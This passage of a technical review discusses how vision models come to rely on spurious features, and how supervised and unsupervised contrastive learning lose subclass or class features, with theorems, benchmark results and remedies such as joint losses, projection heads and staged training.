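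Some newer work tries to avoid choosing an early epoch. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (Kumar, 2026) fully trains the network, then applies a fixed disturbance to each training image. The network classifies majority examples by a shared rule but fits each minority example individually, so the disturbance changes its predictions on minority examples far more often. Rebalancing on this basis raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 57.3% to 80.8% with no group labels at any stage. SPARE reached 91.6%, but it had labelled validation data.

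Fazla and Hashemi discard most of the data instead. They train one network to rely on the spurious feature, by giving more weight to the examples with the lowest loss, and a second network to learn what the first one misses. They use the two networks' losses to score how hard each example's spurious and core features are, then keep a tenth of the training set, mainly examples without an easy spurious feature. Ordinary training on that tenth, without group labels, reached 91.9% on Waterbirds and 83.4% on Colored MNIST, about the same as SPARE.

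The two papers' baselines differ much more than their best results. Training with balanced classes and no other correction scored 81.2% on Waterbirds in Fazla and Hashemi's experiments and 62.8% in Yang and colleagues'. The gain over this baseline is 11 points in the first paper and 29 in the second. Training settings may account for some of that difference. Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, found that a larger learning rate alone makes networks rely less on spurious features on datasets including CelebA and Waterbirds. They argue that the higher rate leads the network to misclassify minority examples with high confidence, so those examples dominate the loss. It is therefore worth tuning ordinary training properly before considering SPARE.

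SPARE can't help if the training data contain no minority examples, because there are none to sample more often. *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (2025) addresses this case by using extra information about a broader class that contains the classes in question. Its method reached 85.6% on the usual Waterbirds data and 83.0% on a version in which every training image follows the correlation.

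Mirzasoleiman's group created two harder test datasets for its code library, SpuCo. SpuCoMNIST places digits on coloured backgrounds and lets researchers set the size and variance of the spurious feature, the two quantities in the noise-to-signal ratio. SpuCoAnimals consists of ImageNet photographs of landbirds, waterbirds, small dogs and big dogs, with backgrounds that correlate with the class.

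In *Invariant Learning via Probability of Sufficient and Necessary Causes* (2023), ordinary training on SpuCoAnimals reached 80.3% average accuracy but only 8.3% on the worst group. Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy to 36.7% and balancing the groups raised it to 41.1%, while average accuracy fell to about 50%. Both methods used the true groups, so better group inference would not be enough on such data, at least with these training methods.

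In *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024) show that method rankings on one benchmark carry over poorly to another. The best method on Waterbirds was the second worst on NICO++, another image benchmark, and results on Waterbirds and CelebA were only mildly correlated. They also argue that nobody should use CelebA as a spurious correlations benchmark, because pairing hair colour with a binary gender label reinforces harmful views of gender.

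Bell and colleagues suggest that someone with a new dataset choose the method that does best on the most similar benchmark. To measure similarity, they train one network normally and another with each example weighted by the inverse of its group's size, then compare how well the two predict the worst group. In their tests, this choice did better on six of eight datasets than the method with the best average across all benchmarks. The measure needs group labels, so it can't be used while the spurious feature is still unknown.

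## Which features contrastive learning keeps and which it loses

SPARE and competing methods correct networks that are trained to predict labels. Contrastive learning instead trains a network to turn each input into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it, so that matched inputs get similar embeddings and unmatched inputs get different ones. People then reuse the embeddings for new tasks, usually by fitting a linear classifier to them, so any feature missing from the embeddings is unavailable for those tasks.

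Unsupervised contrastive learning treats two inputs as a match if they are augmentations of the same image (copies altered by random cropping, colour changes and so on), while supervised contrastive learning matches inputs with the same class label. Supervised training can lead to class collapse, in which a class's subclasses become indistinguishable in the embeddings. Unsupervised training can lead to feature suppression, in which the network fails to learn a class feature because it learns easier, irrelevant features instead. Xue and colleagues analyse both failures with one model of the data.

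### A model of cats and dogs

In this model, an image is a sum of features plus random noise:

*x* = *y*φ₁*v*₁ + (*s*φ₂ + μ)*v*₂ + ρφ_k*v*_k + noise

The class *y* is +1 for dogs and −1 for cats, and the subclass *s* is +1 for fluffy animals and −1 for the rest. The third term is an irrelevant feature such as the background, where ρ could be +1 for grass and −1 for forest. The vectors *v* are at right angles to each other, the numbers φ give the features' sizes, and μ allows fluffiness to have a non-zero average. Of the K features, K − 2 are irrelevant, and each image has only one of those. Augmentation replaces the noise but doesn't change the features.

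The network is linear and produces *p*-dimensional embeddings. It minimises the spectral contrastive loss, which is the average squared similarity of all pairs minus twice the average similarity of matched pairs, where similarity is the inner product of two embeddings. The proofs also assume that inputs have far more dimensions than there are training images and that every combination of class, subclass and background is equally common. Backgrounds are therefore uncorrelated with class, and there is no minority group for a method like SPARE to sample more often.

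### How subclasses disappear

For two balanced classes, the supervised loss amounts to a squared error on the inner product of each pair of image embeddings, with a target of 2 for pairs in the same class and 0 for other pairs. At the minimum, each embedding has a squared length of 2 and an inner product of 2 with every other embedding in its class, which is only possible if they are all identical. A fluffy dog and a short-haired dog in the training set therefore get the same embedding.

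The network may still encode fluffiness. Theorem 4.3 shows that some minimizers of the loss have embeddings from which a linear classifier can predict the fluffiness of new images almost perfectly. Such a network responds both to fluffiness and to the particular noise in each training image, and the two responses cancel on every training image. They don't cancel on a new image, because its noise is different, so the classifier can detect its fluffiness.

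This cancellation requires extra weights that don't lower the loss. The minimum-norm minimizer, which has the smallest weights of all the solutions with the lowest loss, leaves them out. If μ = 0, this minimizer gives fluffiness a weight of exactly zero, so no linear classifier on its embeddings can predict fluffiness better than chance (Theorem 4.4). If μ isn't zero, a trace of fluffiness remains, but it shrinks as the training set grows (Theorem 4.7). Both kinds of minimizer keep the class feature.

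Whether the network keeps subclasses distinct therefore depends on which minimizer training finds. Theorem 4.5 shows that gradient descent can learn the subclass feature early in training. At first, the weights line up with the largest component of the class averages. The average cat and the average dog share a constant and a level of fluffiness, with a combined squared size of 1 + μ². Each differs from this shared part only by the class feature, which has a squared size of φ₁². If the shared part is larger and μ isn't zero, the network learns the shared part first, including fluffiness, even if fluffiness doesn't help tell cats from dogs.

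Xue and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs of 100 kinds of object, grouped into 20 broader classes. They trained a ResNet-18, a smaller version of ResNet-50, on the 20 class labels with the usual supervised contrastive loss. They then measured how well a linear classifier could use the embeddings to tell the 100 subclasses apart. Subclass accuracy rose for about 200 epochs, with some subclasses reaching around 80%, and then fell, while class accuracy never dropped. Testing networks saved partway through training, as well as the final one, could therefore help anyone who needs the subclasses.

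Xue and colleagues conjecture that simplicity bias causes this unlearning. They know that the minimum-norm solution collapses and that gradient descent ends in a collapsed solution, but they have not proved that gradient descent on this loss tends toward the minimum-norm solution. The loss is a form of matrix factorisation, and researchers still disagree about whether gradient descent favours small norm or low rank in such problems.

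A simulation hints at the mechanism. Each update to the weights has one part that pulls them towards the class averages and another that pushes against directions in which the training images vary. The pull was far stronger at first, and the weight on the subclass feature peaked almost exactly when the push became equally strong.

### How backgrounds crowd out the class

Without labels, the network has to tell individual images apart, and it can use many features to do so. In the model, a network with too few dimensions for all the features can reach the lowest loss with any *p* of them, as long as it scales each to the same size in the output. A feature that varies little needs larger weights to reach that size, so the minimum-norm minimizer keeps the features with the largest variance. Theorem 5.1 shows that it gives the class feature zero weight if that feature isn't among the top *p*.

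Suppose there are two kinds of background feature, so that K = 4. Each appears in half the images, so its variance is φ²/2. The network's constant term also takes up a dimension and counts as an entry of 1.

| Feature | Size φ | Entry | 3 dimensions | 4 dimensions | 5 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant term | – | 1 | kept | kept | kept |
| Fluffy or not | 1.0 | 1 | kept | kept | kept |
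| Grass or forest | 1.3 | 0.845 | kept | kept | kept |
| Sand or snow | 1.2 | 0.72 | lost | kept | kept |
| Cat or dog | 0.8 | 0.64 | lost | lost | kept |

With four dimensions, the last feature kept is sand or snow, because it needs a squared weight of about 1/0.72 = 1.39, compared with 1/0.64 = 1.56 for cat or dog. Keeping the class instead gives the same loss but requires larger weights.

Gradient descent behaved like the minimum-norm solution in a simulation of this case. The class feature had a variance of 0.64, and its weight dropped once the variance of a competing irrelevant feature rose above that value. When the two variances were equal, training could end with either feature.

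In the theory behind SPARE, a feature is easy for a classifier to learn if it varies little relative to its size. For an unsupervised contrastive network, the easy features are instead those that vary a lot between images, because they help tell the images apart.

Theorem 5.4 describes a case where contrastive learning suppresses the class feature at any embedding size. It assumes that there are so many possible backgrounds that each training image almost certainly has its own, and that augmentation slightly alters the class and subclass features but leaves the background intact. The background then identifies each image perfectly, while any weight on the class feature would give two augmented copies of the same image different embeddings. The minimum-norm minimizer therefore gives the class feature zero weight.

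Feature suppression also occurs with losses other than the spectral loss. In *Learning the Unlearned*, Zhang, Lan and colleagues (2024) trained networks on images that combine a CIFAR-10 photograph with a handwritten digit in an extra channel. With SimCLR, a widely used unsupervised method, a linear classifier on the embeddings identified 99% of the digits but only 10% of the photographs, which is chance for ten classes. With another method, MoCo-v2, the classifier identified 77% of the photographs. How much a network loses therefore depends heavily on the training method, a dependence the theory doesn't address.

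*Whence the Voice?* (2026) describes a similar effect in networks that learn to locate sounds in images. When an image has two sound sources, the one that matches the audio better at the start of training suppresses the other. A thresholding step in the method makes the effect stronger than in standard contrastive learning.

### What a practitioner can change

**A larger embedding** helps when there are too few dimensions for all the features. Xue and colleagues tested this on RandBit datasets, which add a channel of random bits to each image. The bits are unrelated to the class, but they make images easy to tell apart, and the augmentations don't alter them. Widening a ResNet-18 from 4 to 128 filters in its first block, with the later blocks in proportion, raised subclass accuracy from 34.4% to 76.7% on CIFAR-10 RandBit and from 11.7% to 38.5% on CIFAR-100 RandBit. For CIFAR-10, the subclasses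 are the ten original categories, and the classes are vehicles and animals.

These figures overstate the effect of embedding size because every layer became wider. When Xue and colleagues widened only the last block, by a factor of 16, subclass accuracy on CIFAR-10 RandBit rose from 34.4% to 58.1%. A network with the same embedding size but every layer widened reached 72.0%. On a RandBit version of the MNIST handwritten digits, a larger embedding didn't help when the extra channel had 15 random bits. This case looks more like Theorem 5.4.

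**Augmentations that disrupt the irrelevant feature** remedy that case. For example, if colourful backgrounds suppress learning of the digits in front of them, the augmentations should distort colour. Choosing them requires knowing which features are irrelevant, and a poor choice can destroy a feature that a later task needs, as colour distortion would if the task were to identify birds by their plumage.

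**A joint loss** is a weighted sum of the supervised and unsupervised losses. In the model, the labels ensure that the network keeps the class feature, and the unsupervised part fills the remaining dimensions with the features that vary most. In the example with four dimensions, the network would keep the class, fluffiness and grass or forest, and lose only sand or snow. Under conditions like these, the network provably keeps both class and subclass (Theorem 6.1), although it would still lose a subclass feature with too little variance.

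The joint loss raised subclass accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 26.1% to 41.4%, compared with the supervised loss alone. On MNIST RandBit, it raised class accuracy from 61.2% to 79.4%, compared with the unsupervised loss alone. The gains were smaller on CIFAR-100 RandBit, where both failures can occur:

| Loss | Subclass accuracy | Class accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 28.1% | 61.1% |
| Unsupervised | 34.1% | 52.3% |
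| Joint | 35.7% | 63.9% |

The proof of Theorem 6.1 works for any fixed mix of the two losses, but this doesn't carry over to the losses that people commonly use. Lee, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Preventing Class Collapse in Supervised Contrastive Learning*, object that practitioners rarely use the spectral loss and that the assumptions about the data are strict. For the more common loss, they prove that the best embeddings avoid collapse exactly when the unsupervised share α is above a threshold. For *m* classes with many examples each, the threshold is close to

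*m* / (*m* − 1 + e^(*m*/((*m* − 1)τ)))

where τ is the temperature, a setting that controls how strongly the loss concentrates on the most similar pairs. With ten classes, α must be above 0.55 at τ = 0.5 and above 0.80 at τ = 0.9. At the common setting of τ = 0.1, almost any unsupervised share is enough, as long as it is a little more than one divided by the number of examples per class. Lowering the temperature may therefore be an easier fix than changing the mix.

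Lee and colleagues' proof only covers collapse on the training images, because it treats the embeddings as points that can move freely, with no network producing them. Theorem 4.3 shows that such collapse need not extend to new images.

The benefit for later tasks can also be small. Lee and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on 100 ImageNet classes and tested it on 11 other datasets. Average accuracy was 68.0% with the supervised loss alone, 63.1% with the unsupervised loss alone and 69.1% with an equal mix of the two. The supervised network did well even though the embeddings of each class had almost collapsed.

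**The choice of layer** may explain why. Like most people who use contrastive learning, Lee and colleagues trained with a projection head (a small network on top of the main one) and removed it before testing on other tasks. They measured collapse after the head and accuracy before it. Xue, Gan and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Benefits of Projection Head for Representation Learning*, show that the layers before the head keep features that the final output loses. In a two-layer linear network, a feature with weight γ before the head has weight γ² after it, so a feature with half the weight of another before the head has a quarter of the other's weight after it. For a simplified non-linear network with suitable initial weights, they prove that the subclass feature's weight falls to zero after the head but not before it.

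They tested this on CIFAR-100 with the supervised contrastive loss and the 20 broad labels. Subclass accuracy was 36.0% before the head and 25.7% after it, and a network trained without a head reached 21.8%. Class accuracy differed by less than two points between the two layers. Strong weight decay, a penalty that shrinks weights during training, can remove the advantage because it also shrinks weights that aren't needed to minimize the loss. Using the layer before the head takes no extra work, so it makes sense to try it before changing the loss.

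**Training in stages** takes more work and produces larger embeddings, but nobody has to know in advance which feature is missing. After each stage, Zhang and colleagues cluster the embeddings, and in the next stage the network only has to distinguish each image from others in its cluster. Those images share the features it has already learned, so it has to find new ones. Combining the embeddings from three stages gave 87% accuracy on the CIFAR-10 photographs, compared with 29% for SimCLR at the best temperature they tried. Accuracy on the digits stayed at about 99%.

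### Image-text models

CLIP and similar models apply contrastive learning to images and their captions. They can classify an image without further training by comparing its embedding with those of phrases such as "a photo of a dog". In *Understanding the Robustness of Multi-modal Contrastive Learning to Distribution Shift*, Xue, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) argue that the preference for features that vary a lot can protect these models from spurious features.

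Their example is a set of cow photographs taken mostly on grass. The grass looks much the same in every picture, while the cows differ in shape and colour. A classifier tends to learn the grass because it is more consistent. An image-text model also has to match each cow picture with its own caption rather than those of other cow pictures, and the grass does little to tell the pictures apart.

In a setting with two classes and linear encoders, the core feature has variance σ² and the spurious feature has very little variance. The image-text model gives the core feature a weight of about 1 + σ² and the spurious feature a weight of at most 1. With σ = 1 and enough data, the image-text model reaches at least 81% accuracy when the spurious correlation no longer holds, close to the 85% maximum for any model. Ordinary supervised training reaches at most 67%. On examples that contradict the correlation,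 the image-text model reaches 69% and supervised training at most 33%.

A second mechanism uses information from other classes. If every picture labelled "tree" has green leaves, a classifier may treat green as part of being a tree. Captions that mention bare trees in pictures of wolves or ski resorts can teach an image-text model that a tree need not be green.

Both mechanisms depend on what the captions mention. Describing how individual cows look makes the model more robust, while describing variations in the grass makes almost no difference. If captions only repeat the class label, the advantage over supervised training disappears. This suggests that people assembling training data would benefit from describing the main object in detail and naming other objects in the picture.

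The experiments on real photographs are clearer evidence for the mechanisms than for the size of the benefit. Robustness fell when Xue and colleagues replaced captions with labels, and when they stopped contrasting images with captions from the same class. But the image-text models were more robust than supervised ones only in the sense that their accuracy fell less on shifted data. Their accuracy was lower on ordinary test data and about the same on shifted data.

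Tests of full-size CLIP models also show a partial benefit. *From What to How* (2025) found that CLIP was more robust to spurious correlations than linear classifiers, and that larger versions did better. The paper also identified over 220 failure cases, some due to spurious visual features. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) describes CLIP identifying a water ouzel, a bird that lives by streams, from the surrounding water.

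Feature suppression also affects CLIP, which, for example, gives very similar embeddings to pictures of a rabbit facing left and a rabbit facing right. Zhang and colleagues applied their staged training to CLIP and tested it on MMVP, a benchmark of image pairs that CLIP tends to confuse. Average accuracy rose from 20.0% to 32.6%. Judging from the percentages, there were probably only 15 test items for each of the nine kinds of difference, so the gain is about 17 correct answers out of 135. Accuracy on orientation and direction, which includes differences like the rabbit's, fell from 26.7% to 6.7%.
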